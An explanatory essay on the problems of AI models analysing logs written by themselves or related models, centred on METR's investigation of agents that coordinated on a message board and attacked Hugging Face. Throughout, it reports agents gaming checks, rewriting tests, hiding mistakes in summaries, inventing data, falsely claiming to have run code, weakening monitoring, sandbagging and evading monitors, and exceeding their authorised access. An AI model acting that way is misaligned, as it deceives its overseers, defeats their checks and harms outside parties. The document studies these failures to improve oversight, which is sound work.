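# Methodological problems when an AI system analyses records it produced itself

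## What it means for an AI system to study its own records

An AI system studies its own records when a language model reads, sorts or summarises text that it or a closely related model produced earlier. Developers and outside researchers now routinely use models this way to study chat conversations, the logs of software agents and the internal paperwork of AI laboratories. The work resembles older research in which people sort interviews or case files into categories, except that the model doing the sorting may be the same as the model under study, or come from the same company. This affects how far anyone can trust the resulting numbers.

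### What a run leaves behind

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training, and on its context, the text it has been given so far. In a chatbot run, the context is mostly a person's messages and the model's replies. In an agent run, the model writes a command, for instance to open a file or run a program, and surrounding software executes it and adds the result to the context. This loop repeats until the task ends or the budget runs out. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action.

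The surrounding software can store all of this. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several other bodies, uses "log" for any record generated by the use of an AI system. This includes the instructions and messages, the model's replies, reasoning and tool calls, the tool outputs, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. A transcript is the stored sequence of one run. "Record" is the broadest term, since it also covers the summary or status report that an agent writes about its own work.

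The most important evidence in a log can be in its routine parts, such as error messages. In AgentHarm, a set of tests for AI agents, researchers discovered only later that error messages had exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in an evaluation. Nobody could have found this from records that kept the model's replies but not the tool outputs. The documentation of *Transect* (2026), a software package for analysing long agent runs, states that what a reviewer can inspect with it depends on the details in the source records.

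### How a second run reads the first

A model keeps nothing from one run to the next unless a person or program puts it back into the context. So a model that analyses a transcript has no memory of the events in it, even if it produced every line. It receives the transcript as a document, along with a question, definitions of the categories and a format for the answer. It then generates a label the way it generates any other text. The model that does this is the analyst model. The process is self-analysis when the analyst model also produced the records or is closely related to the model that did.

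In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), an analyst model receives a system prompt (the standing instructions for a run), a question, the reasoning a model wrote and the answer it gave. The analyst returns one of three labels ("consistent", "inconsistent" or "not applicable"), a subtype, a confidence rating, one-sentence summaries of the reasoning and the answer, and a short justification. The prompt forbids it to judge whether the answer is factually right. The researchers tried three different models as the analyst and found that the choice mattered, so the labels depend partly on which model assigns them.

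A model can find cases that a word search misses, though a word search is cheaper and doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know how often agents had refused to carry out security exercises, so they searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search caught a few refusals and missed others, because models refused in varied language and sometimes stopped working on the task without using any of those words. A model given definitions of four grades of refusal can pick up cases like these.

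An analyst model can also fail in ways a word search cannot. Dubois and colleagues report that their analyst models sometimes continued the exercise in the transcript instead of grading it. The transcript is a half-finished task in the form the model was trained to continue, and only the wording of the prompt marks it as something to be judged. Their fix was to state the job explicitly and mark where the transcript begins and ends. Analyst models also sometimes described things that were plainly absent from the transcript, so the guide recommends having them cite the relevant lines.

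To find out how often such errors occur, a researcher needs reference labels, which are judgements made independently of the analyst model and used as the standard of correctness. These may come from a mechanical test or from people. Dubois and colleagues advise that human raters should ideally see neither the model's labels nor the result the researcher expects.

### Degrees of "self"

"The model analysed its own transcripts" can describe several quite different arrangements. What separates them is how much the analyst shares with the producer.

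| Who does the analysis | Context | Weights | Training data | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The producer, later in the same conversation | Shared, as far as it still fits | Same | Same | Same |
| Another instance of the same model | Only what the researcher supplies | Same | Same | Same |
| A later version | Only what the researcher supplies | Changed | Probably much overlap | Same |
| A sister model, developed alongside | Only what the researcher supplies | Different | Probably much overlap | Same |
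| Any other model of the same developer | Only what the researcher supplies | Different | Some overlap | Same |

Each column raises a different problem. An agent that reports on its work at the end of a run still has its earlier reasoning in the context, including any mistaken beliefs, and its report will tend to build on those beliefs. A fresh instance lacks that history but has the same weights, so whatever in the model led to an error in the work may lead to the same error in the grading. A later version may have lost some of those habits and kept others, and the version number is not enough to tell which. Shared ownership is a different kind of problem because it involves people's decisions. The company that built both models also decides what to measure and what to publish.

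Real studies mix these degrees. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluation group used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the logs of a hacking incident. About 5% of the agents involved were instances of Sol, and about 95% were instances of an internal OpenAI research model. Brand names obscure these differences. "Claude", the name of Anthropic's models, covers every row of the table, so the statement that Claude classified Claude's conversations doesn't specify the degree.

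Comparisons across developers have a related problem. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* used one fixed analyst model for every model it studied, to put all the measurements on the same scale. This is sensible, but if one of the models compared is related to the analyst, only that model's results come from self-analysis.

A model from another developer belongs below the bottom row. It has a different owner and different weights, but even it is usually not fully independent, because it has learned from much of the same public text.

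### What people use it for, and why

The largest use is classifying user conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes an early system at Anthropic in which a model extracts the topic of each conversation, software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. A second use is reading agents' logs, either to check that a test measured what it was meant to measure or, as in METR's case, to reconstruct an incident. A third, newer use is estimating how much of a company's AI research its own models perform, as Anthropic does in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

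Volume is the main reason for all three. The United Nations University puts ChatGPT's traffic at over 2.5 billion messages a day in *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. No staff could read more than a small fraction of that. Tamkin and colleagues reported that running their system over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. A person spending one minute on each would need close to 1,700 hours, most of a working year. At such low prices, the analysis can run continuously. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) moved from seven-day samples to sampling some conversations every day.

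Agent transcripts make the problem worse because each one is so long. The security evaluation that Dubois and colleagues use as their worked example had 40 tasks, ran each one ten times and allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per run, so a single evaluation could use up to a billion tokens. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), presents AI-assisted reading as a way for evaluators to keep up as agents work on longer tasks. Inside a laboratory, people may review only a tiny share of the transcripts. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week, or one for every 2,000 flagged, reach a person.

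Privacy is another reason to have automated tools, rather than people, read the records. OpenAI said that in its large study of ChatGPT use, automated tools categorised user messages and researchers did not read them. Users have good reason to want this, but it also means that nobody on the research team could notice a faulty category by reading the messages.

Volume and privacy explain why a model reads the records, but not fully why it is so often the model that produced them or a related model. Convenience is probably part of the reason, since a developer already runs its own models and is reluctant to send private conversations to a competitor. Quality is another part. Dubois and colleagues recommend the most recent and capable models as analysts, and for a leading developer, its own newest model is an obvious candidate.

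### Four separations

Consider a study of how politely call-centre staff treat customers. A machine tapes the calls. Hired coders, who have never worked there, label each tape from a written guide. A university pays for the work and gains nothing from either answer. The tapes go into an archive where another team can label them again. The study relies on four separations, which are so ordinary that its methods section might not mention them:

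- The subject does not write the archive.
- The coder is not the coded.
- The analyst has no stake in the result.
- Someone else can check.

Plenty of respectable research breaches one of these. Dubois and colleagues had a researcher label the validation set for their own refusal detector, reasoning that refusal is fairly objective, which seems fine. Self-analysis strains all four at once, and the same company is often on both sides of each one.

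Suppose a company has 1,000 transcripts of its coding agent, one per task. It gives them to fresh instances of the same agent and asks, "Was the task completed?" The analysis reports that 880 tasks were completed, but the agent completed only 700.

Sixty of the extra 180 come from the archive. On long tasks, the agent saves space by replacing the early part of its transcript with a summary it writes. In these runs, the agent had switched off a failing test, but its summary leaves this out, so the stored record shows a fix followed by passing tests. The analyst model labels the runs "completed", and so would a careful human, because the record no longer contains any evidence that the test was switched off.

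Another 70 errors arise because the system classifying the transcripts also produced them. In these cases the transcript does show that the agent could not repair the program and instead rewrote the test to accept the wrong answer. An outside programmer would call this a failure, but a model with the same weights as the agent is now judging the solution, and it concludes that the tests pass. Repeating the classification gives the same 70 errors, so the result looks reliable. These errors can occur without favouritism, although Dubois and colleagues also list graders' tendency to favour their own or similar models' outputs among the biases to control for. Sociologists use the term reflexivity for cases where a study's methods or claims apply to the study itself. For example, if the analysis had found that this agent overlooks rewritten tests, that finding would have been a reason to doubt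 the analysis.

The last 50 come from the company's stake in the result. In these runs, the agent did two of the three things the user asked for, and employees of the company that sells the agent define whether that counts as completed. Both definitions are defensible, so the employees can choose the one that gives a higher completion rate without being dishonest. The analyst model applies whichever definition it receives.

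The company then publishes "88% of tasks completed" and keeps the transcripts private because they contain customers' code. Without outside checking, the other 180 errors remain, though no new ones are added. Giving outsiders partial access helps only to a limited extent. In a real case, after METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic, co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

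The invented errors are all too generous, but a real analyst model can also be too harsh, or miss a success that the transcript barely mentions. Companies do ask models this kind of question. Anthropic (2026) produced the measures in the January edition of its Economic Index by asking Claude specific questions about Claude transcripts, including how successful Claude was. Anthropic uses these success rates to weight its estimate of how much of each occupation Claude can perform, so inflated success labels would also inflate a figure about the labour market.

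Human review would correct only part of the error. Suppose the company has people read a random 100 of the 1,000 transcripts, using its own definition of "completed". On average, they will catch the 7 runs with rewritten tests. They will miss the 6 runs whose summaries hide a disabled test, because they read the same archive. They will also count the 5 partial jobs as completed, because they follow the same definition. Their estimate will be about 81%, which is closer than 88% but still well above the true 70%. Running the finished programs against the original tests would expose both the disabled and the rewritten tests. It would not settle how to count the partial jobs, which depends on who defines "completed".

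## An investigation in which AI agents read the logs of AI agents

Three researchers investigated a real incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. They had to work out what about 1,200 AI agents had done over several days, and why, mostly from the records the agents left behind. They had no check as simple as the one available to the company in the invented example, which could have run its agent's finished programs against the original tests. The researchers could read only a small fraction of the records themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that some of the agents had also run on, do most of the reading.

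### The incident and the records

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The test's developers did not intend it, but this is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the targets. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many found they could leave notes for one another in a shared software store, and the notes grew into a message board. According to METR, roughly 700 agents on the board later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them seem to have been looking for information that would help them trick the program that would score their work.

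Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They expected to spend two days in OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total between late July and 16 August. They published their report on 26 August.

The investigation ended with two sets of records. One was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had split up to send, and about 63,000 were ordinary messages. The other was about 1,300 transcripts with their chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts alone to roughly 10,000 novels. At ten hours a novel, one person would need about 50 working years to read them.

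In what the investigators called a sweep, Sol went through every transcript in pieces small enough to read at once, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed the relevant entries in each piece, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent then read the top-rated entries and some random ones, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions and the most noteworthy anecdotes. The investigators read these write-ups and checked what they could against the original transcripts. So a statement about how often agents tried to deceive people had usually passed through Sol twice before a person saw it.

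The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in free credits and raised their rate limit for Sol from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The analysis then also became too large to read. Sol's agents produced well over a thousand pages, and for three of the twelve sweeps the investigators had time to take in little of the result.

### How much of this was Sol reading Sol

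Sol made up only about 5% of the agents. The rest ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release and which METR calls HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". Of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI supplied for the third visit, 122 (about 10%) came from Sol. The analyst had the same weights as the agent it was judging only in those transcripts, since the others came from a different OpenAI model.

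An outsider can't tell how much training HPIM shared with GPT‑5.6 Sol, because OpenAI redacted some of what METR had written about how the company trained and used HPIM. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does describe HPIM as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol".

The investigators could not question HPIM either. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers had no access. This ruled out experiments such as giving HPIM an ExploitGym task that had a real solution and watching whether it still looked for ways to cheat. The investigators had to infer its motives from what it had written at the time.

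### Errors, slant and possible deception

METR gives three reasons for counting its reliance on Sol as a limitation. The most obvious is that Sol made mistakes. One Sol agent left a large amount of material out of the data for an early draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also raised false alarms. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were correct. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", after the slang term for careless AI-generated text. He wrote that the outputs were often missing key details, wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

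Some figures also depended on how Sol interpreted the question. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used laxer criteria and included some other kinds of tampering, were around 50%. METR thinks Sol interpreted the later question too narrowly, so 20% is probably an underestimate, but nobody knows by how much.

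METR's second concern is that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that wrote this up did not clearly say that the act was malicious and deceptive, and METR calls its account substantially misleading. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the episode, it suggested that the first analyst may have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, partly because the agent that submitted the change had approval from "the board". Albergotti points out that this was the agents' own unauthorised message board. Wijk told reporters that the main trouble with the AI analysis was that "it was very credulous", according to an article carried by The Indian Express.

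METR saw neither analyst straightforwardly lie. A more mundane explanation is that the logs gave them mostly the agents' side of the story, since an agent's chain of thought is partly a running justification of what it is doing. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking them too. The logs also use the agents' own vocabulary. Wijk said that their private terms, such as "poisoned", often confused Sol. The human investigators also misread a term, thinking until their third visit that "PHASEONE" was a stage in some project when it was the name of an agent.

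Sol's kinship with the agents whose transcripts it read may also have contributed. Models can judge an action more mildly when the context presents it as their own (self-attribution bias), though Sol was reading these actions as the work of other agents. To help separate kinship from general credulity, the investigators could have checked whether Sol judged the 122 Sol transcripts more leniently than HPIM's, allowing for differences in what the two models did, and given some of the transcripts to another company's model. METR reports neither comparison, so the evidence shows that Sol was too charitable but not that kinship was the cause.

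METR also worries that Sol's choice of anecdotes made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were, so the slant may not always have made them look more innocent.

Sol might also have misled the investigators on purpose. Instances of the same model had just cooperated extensively with other agents in activity they knew to be out of bounds, and METR says that reading about this could have made colluding more salient to Sol. The investigators did not notice Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have. Greenblatt says they had no strong reason to expect sabotage. The novelist Robin Sloan notes that a model searching the transcripts of its "cousins" for misdeeds could simply report that it had found none.

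For this reason, the findings that agents did *not* do something deserve the least trust. Sol's sweep found only rare and weak signs that agents had tried to avoid detection by people. Careless reading, a charitable slant or deception could each produce that result. OpenAI's researchers had formed the same impression, which gives the finding some support. METR says that its sweeps cannot rule out much clearer examples, especially if there were only a few.

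### The missing transcripts

The biggest gap in the early findings came from the selection of transcripts, not from how well Sol read them. For the first two visits, the investigators worked with a set that grew to about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. One would expect such a set to contain most of the attack.

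On the second visit, they tested this by drawing 100 random messages from the board and asking a Sol agent to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and Sol found the author of only three. OpenAI later searched in more detail and found six. It also repeated the test with 2,000 random messages. It picked out about 300 that were very clearly about the attack and could trace 25% of these to the 285 transcripts. METR thinks the true share is probably slightly higher, because such searches miss some matches. By all of these counts, most of the attack messages came from agents whose transcripts the investigators had never seen.

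Of the fifteen authors, six could be found, and Sol found three of them. The numbers are tiny, but this is one of the few places in the investigation where anyone used a better search to check what Sol had missed.

The investigators had already sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader collection of data on 3 August, and said they were also happy to go ahead with what they had if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing data, saying it would need substantial additional time to assemble everything. After its own replication, OpenAI invited the investigators back to work on a fuller set, which it had selected with a plain text search for the message board's address.

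This changed the account considerably. Greenblatt writes that the investigators learned only on the third visit how the agents had divided their work into large projects, and that one agent had played a central part in organising them. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, which an earlier sweep for deception had missed. The version of the report that METR had submitted on 7 August included none of these findings, although it warned that important events might be missing. The investigators learned what share of the attack they were missing by comparing the transcripts with a separate record, the board. Better prompts or a more careful analyst could not have given them that figure.

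### Which findings had an outside anchor

METR repeated the tracing test on the full set, with 100 new messages from the days of the incident. A Sol agent found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. For another six, it found only the probable author or the author of a script that had sent the message. It could not trace the remaining one. METR concludes that agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it, because many are missing part of the agent's run. One miss in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share as low as about 95%, so "well over" is slightly too strong.

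Sol also did this search, but that matters less here because the board and the transcripts are separate records, and the text of a message either appears in both or doesn't. A person can check a claimed match in a minute. A careless search by Sol would mostly make the set look less complete than it is, which is the safer error.

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so Sol agents helped to build a program that found moments when an agent had seen a clock and estimated the times in between. The investigators tested it by hiding known times and comparing them with the program's estimates. Over about 139,000 cases the median error was 12 seconds. However, the known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches that were easy to estimate, and the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. OpenAI then supplied exact times for 20 actions. The program was right to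 within seconds for the ten where it had relied on a clock reading, and to within a few minutes for the ten between readings. This sample was small, but its times came from outside the program's method.

Hugging Face's own account of the break-in provided another point of reference. METR relied on that account and OpenAI's for some of the technical details, and the date Hugging Face gives for cutting off access matches the transcripts.

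The counts are worded similarly but differ in reliability. The estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board is fairly secure, because it comes from a text search for the board's address, which returned 1,196 transcripts and required no judgement. The estimate that about 700 of those agents joined the attack comes from one of Sol's sweeps. It is among the most widely repeated figures from the affair, but METR gives no error rate that readers could use to correct it.

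Claims about motive have the least support. The investigators had Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag the reasons each one gave. Sol tagged 97 as interested in the scoring program or access to it, and 89 as wanting a solution to their task or other agents' past attempts at one. When it had to name a single main motive, it chose understanding the scorer for around 60% and finding solutions or past attempts for roughly 30%. METR considers these two often ambiguous and says it had no time to inspect the labels in detail. The quotations in the report show that some agents reasoned in each of these ways, but the number that did so is Sol's estimate.

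### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions. OpenAI had asked for one of these, whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and how OpenAI had handled the incident. It also left out much of what the agents did. According to OpenAI, which published its own technical report the same day, agents had been leaving each other notes since May. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and METR says that this continued after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, said in the article carried by The Indian Express that the outside investigation had covered only a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts".

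Within this scope, OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It limited direct quotations from chains of thought to thirty. METR's private version had more than 100, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and in response METR made corrections and changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

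Readers cannot verify that, because the logs stayed in OpenAI's offices, and the investigators could no longer check them after leaving. In several footnotes, METR says it added an anecdote while away from the offices and could not confirm a detail, such as whether an agent had carried out a plan.

METR accepted the free credits but took no payment. It also discloses that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that the investigators knew their actions might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR says this pressure affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, which it does not list, but that it stands by its substantive conclusions. Its relationship with OpenAI also predates the investigation. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June evaluation of Sol too (METR, 2026).

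*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) objects that a company with strong incentives of its own decided who the investigators were and what they saw. That describes the terms accurately, but in practice OpenAI gave more than it had first agreed to, and its larger replication showed how incomplete its first selection of transcripts had been. That result is easier to believe because it counts against OpenAI. Still, while the replication and the 20 exact times are independent of Sol's judgement, both came from OpenAI, the company that made Sol.

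### The case for doing it anyway

METR argues that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. This is hard to dispute, since reading the logs would have taken a person something like 50 years. Different prompts improved the results somewhat, but METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors and written far more useful reports. It is therefore less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

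The defence justifies using a model, but it is less clear that it justifies using only OpenAI's models. Sol was the obvious choice because OpenAI was offering free credits for it and the logs could not leave the building. METR does not say whether it could have brought in another developer's model, even for a small sample. The time available was also negotiable, as the two extra visits show.

Greenblatt doubts that more capable analysts will solve the problem by themselves, though they might have helped here. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying, and the incident was still not easy to understand. Each could take in only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, and he adds that AI agents may themselves have trouble getting useful analysis from sub-agents. He expects such investigations to get harder because he thinks agents' ability to carry out large, unwanted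 projects is growing faster than anyone's ability to understand what they are doing. In this case the agents at least reasoned and wrote to each other in natural language, which he thinks future systems may not do.

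## How the record is made and what it leaves out

The most reliable figures in the Hugging Face investigation came from text that software had stored automatically, and the least reliable came from the agents' explanations of their own reasons. Every agent log contains both kinds of text, and each is prone to different errors.

### What software captures and what the model writes

The software around a model records its tool calls, their outputs, file changes and usually the time of each, whether or not the model mentions them. The model writes the rest: its chain of thought, summaries of its earlier work, status reports and commit messages (short descriptions of changes to shared code). A recorded tool call shows that the model ran a command, but not why. A status report shows only that the model wrote it, not that its claims are true.

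OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When the user challenged this, Sol found that the script assigned the known answer and that the integral it had claimed to evaluate never produced the result. The draft alone gave no reason to doubt the claim, but someone who read the script could have found the problem.

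Captured records can also survive deletion. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

This advantage disappears if the agent can write to the log. Some of METR's transcripts contained falsified entries, so an entry that looks like a tool output may not have come from a tool.

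### One long run, step by step

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compile yearly rainfall at 40 weather stations over 20 years, which is 800 values. The agent works for five hours.

An AI agent's download script prints 3,000 lines. To save space, the surrounding software passes only the first and last 100 to the model. The model therefore never receives a warning in the middle that one station's gauge had stopped working for four years and recorded zeros. If the software stores only the shortened output, later readers can't find the warning either. If it stores the full output, a later reader may conclude that the agent saw the warning and ignored it. To avoid both problems, the log has to keep the full output and mark where the software cut it.

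An hour later, the agent notices that three other stations have no data for 2009 and 2010. It estimates the six missing values from neighbouring stations. It also notes in its chain of thought that the final report should mention the estimates, so it has done nothing wrong up to this point.

Then the context fills up, and the agent replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step that OpenAI calls compaction. The summary reads "data complete for all 40 stations, gaps filled" and omits the plan to mention the estimates. From then on, the agent treats all 800 values as measurements, and its chain of thought is consistent with that. In the final report, the agent writes that it compiled 800 values from the stations' archives.

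| Record | Produced by | The four false zeros | The six estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full output of the download script | Software | Explained by the warning | Made later, so absent |
| Shortened output | Software | Warning missing | Made later, so absent |
| File changes | Software | Zeros, with no explanation | A script writes six new values |
| Chain of thought before the summary | Model | Not mentioned | Explained, with a plan to report them |
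| Summary | Model | Not mentioned | "Gaps filled" |
| Final report | Model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

An analyst who receives only the second half of this run will find no sign of a problem. An analyst can easily end up with only that half, because some systems store only the latest context and an analyst model often has to read a long transcript in pieces. The file changes would still reveal the estimates, but only if someone asked where the six values came from.

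The agent in this example loses a caveat by accident, but OpenAI has found that agents can also leave information out of their summaries deliberately. On 16 September 2026, the company disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour, mostly from training and testing. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to its summaries to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* describes an agent that could not find some historical figures and proposed making up plausible values and telling the user only if asked. It also describes an agent that noticed that some sources did not match their version labels and told its continuation not to mention it. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*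 reports that the continuations often obeyed.

Mediafax also reports that OpenAI detected such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during Sol's training, and in 0.27% during the training of its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The share of affected runs could be much higher, since a long run contains many summaries. If a run had ten summaries, each with an independent 2.15% risk, about one run in five would contain at least one such instruction. The true share is probably lower, because an agent that hides something once has a reason to keep hiding it, which would concentrate the instructions in fewer runs. Both percentages also exclude losses like the one in the rainfall example, because a summary that merely drops a caveat contains no instruction for a monitor to find.

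In a separate case, an unreleased model of the Astra family put instructions unrelated to its task into 27 summaries. In one, it instructed the next instance to ignore the developer's messages. In another passage, quoted in Martin (2026), *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, the model described itself as "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots". OpenAI called the behaviour extremely rare and saw no obvious reward that would explain it. The summaries dated from 18 July and the company discovered them on 9 August, so even a blatant entry in a stored record can go unnoticed for three weeks.

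### How much a chain of thought discloses

The chain of thought preserved the agent's plan in the rainfall example, and investigators rely on it heavily to judge motive. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. Nobody can read that process directly, so researchers usually look for behaviour that the written reasoning cannot account for, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains.

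In the best-known test, researchers plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. After adjusting for switches that would have happened by chance, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the team trained models on tasks with a built-in loophole. The models learned to exploit it on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

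A reader of those chains of thought would have missed most of what influenced the answers. But Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR (2025) object in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* that a hint in a multiple-choice question is unusually easy to leave out, because the model needs no working to use it. If a model has to reason at length to exploit something, much of that reasoning has to appear in the text. By this argument, a chain of thought is poor evidence about small influences but better evidence about an elaborate plan, such as a multi-stage break-in.

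*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* looked for unfaithfulness using standard test questions with no planted hints. One sign of it was a model changing its line of argument to give the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", with a plausible argument each time. Models that reason at length before answering did better than others, but still showed some unfaithfulness.

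In an older method, researchers cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, then see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably relied little on the missing or altered steps. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews these methods, notes that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. So a study of one model on exam questions cannot supply an error rate for the same model's logs from a week of programming.

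*Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well an outside reader can detect a given behaviour from the text. A chain of thought can be accurate in every step and still omit a factor the reader needs. Monitorability is the more useful property for an analyst looking for misconduct, and according to OpenAI's own evidence it has recently got worse.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting that Astra has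 "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than Sol.

OpenAI cautions that most of these tests instructed the model to hide, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions in its alignment evaluations. OpenAI saw no evidence of a hidden code in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits METR's argument, though this limit may not hold as models learn to do more without writing it down.

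A less informative chain of thought also makes it harder to compare successive models. Suppose an older model cheats in 10% of its runs and describes the cheating in 80% of those. An analyst who relies on the chain of thought will find cheating in 8% of runs. If a newer model cheats just as often but describes it only 40% of the time, that figure falls to 4%. OpenAI reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. That may well reflect better conduct, but if the flags depended on incriminating reasoning, some of the fall could have occurred because Astra described its misbehaviour less often.

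OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how graders or monitors will treat an answer. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it revised a section on metagaming to stress that it currently measures only what the model verbalises in its chain of thought.

### Reports of work that never happened

A status report has a further weakness, because its readers are usually the people who will judge the work. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a 2025 study by the research organisation Transluce, found that OpenAI's model frequently claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. In one case, it claimed to have run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. In another conversation, it gave the user a large number that it called prime and said it had tested. When the user showed that the number was not prime, the model blamed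 a copying error rather than admit that it had not run a test.

Transluce suggested that o3 may make up plausible stories about how it reached an answer partly because it has no record of its reasoning. The software discards the model's chain of thought between a user's messages, so o3 could not consult it when someone asked. Whatever the cause, checking the tool calls would have settled whether the story was true, since o3 had made none.

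Agents that do have tools make similar claims. In another of OpenAI's September cases, an internal model used a leaked access key while looking for a company's earnings figures. It still could not retrieve them, so it invented figures and said they came from the website the user had asked for. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that in October OpenAI disclosed two cases of agents weakening its monitoring, and that in one case the agent wrongly denied the change.

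The chain of thought can be more candid than the model's summary for the user. The UK AI Security Institute found that Sol frequently omitted cheating from its summaries or played it down, while its chain of thought described the same strategies as cheating. Forkast reports that in 76% of the runs in which Sol actively continued an act of sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it. Monitors that saw only the model's actions were also much less reliable than monitors that saw its reasoning, so the chain of thought is still needed alongside captured records. For example, a command to edit a file can look innocent without the reason for it.

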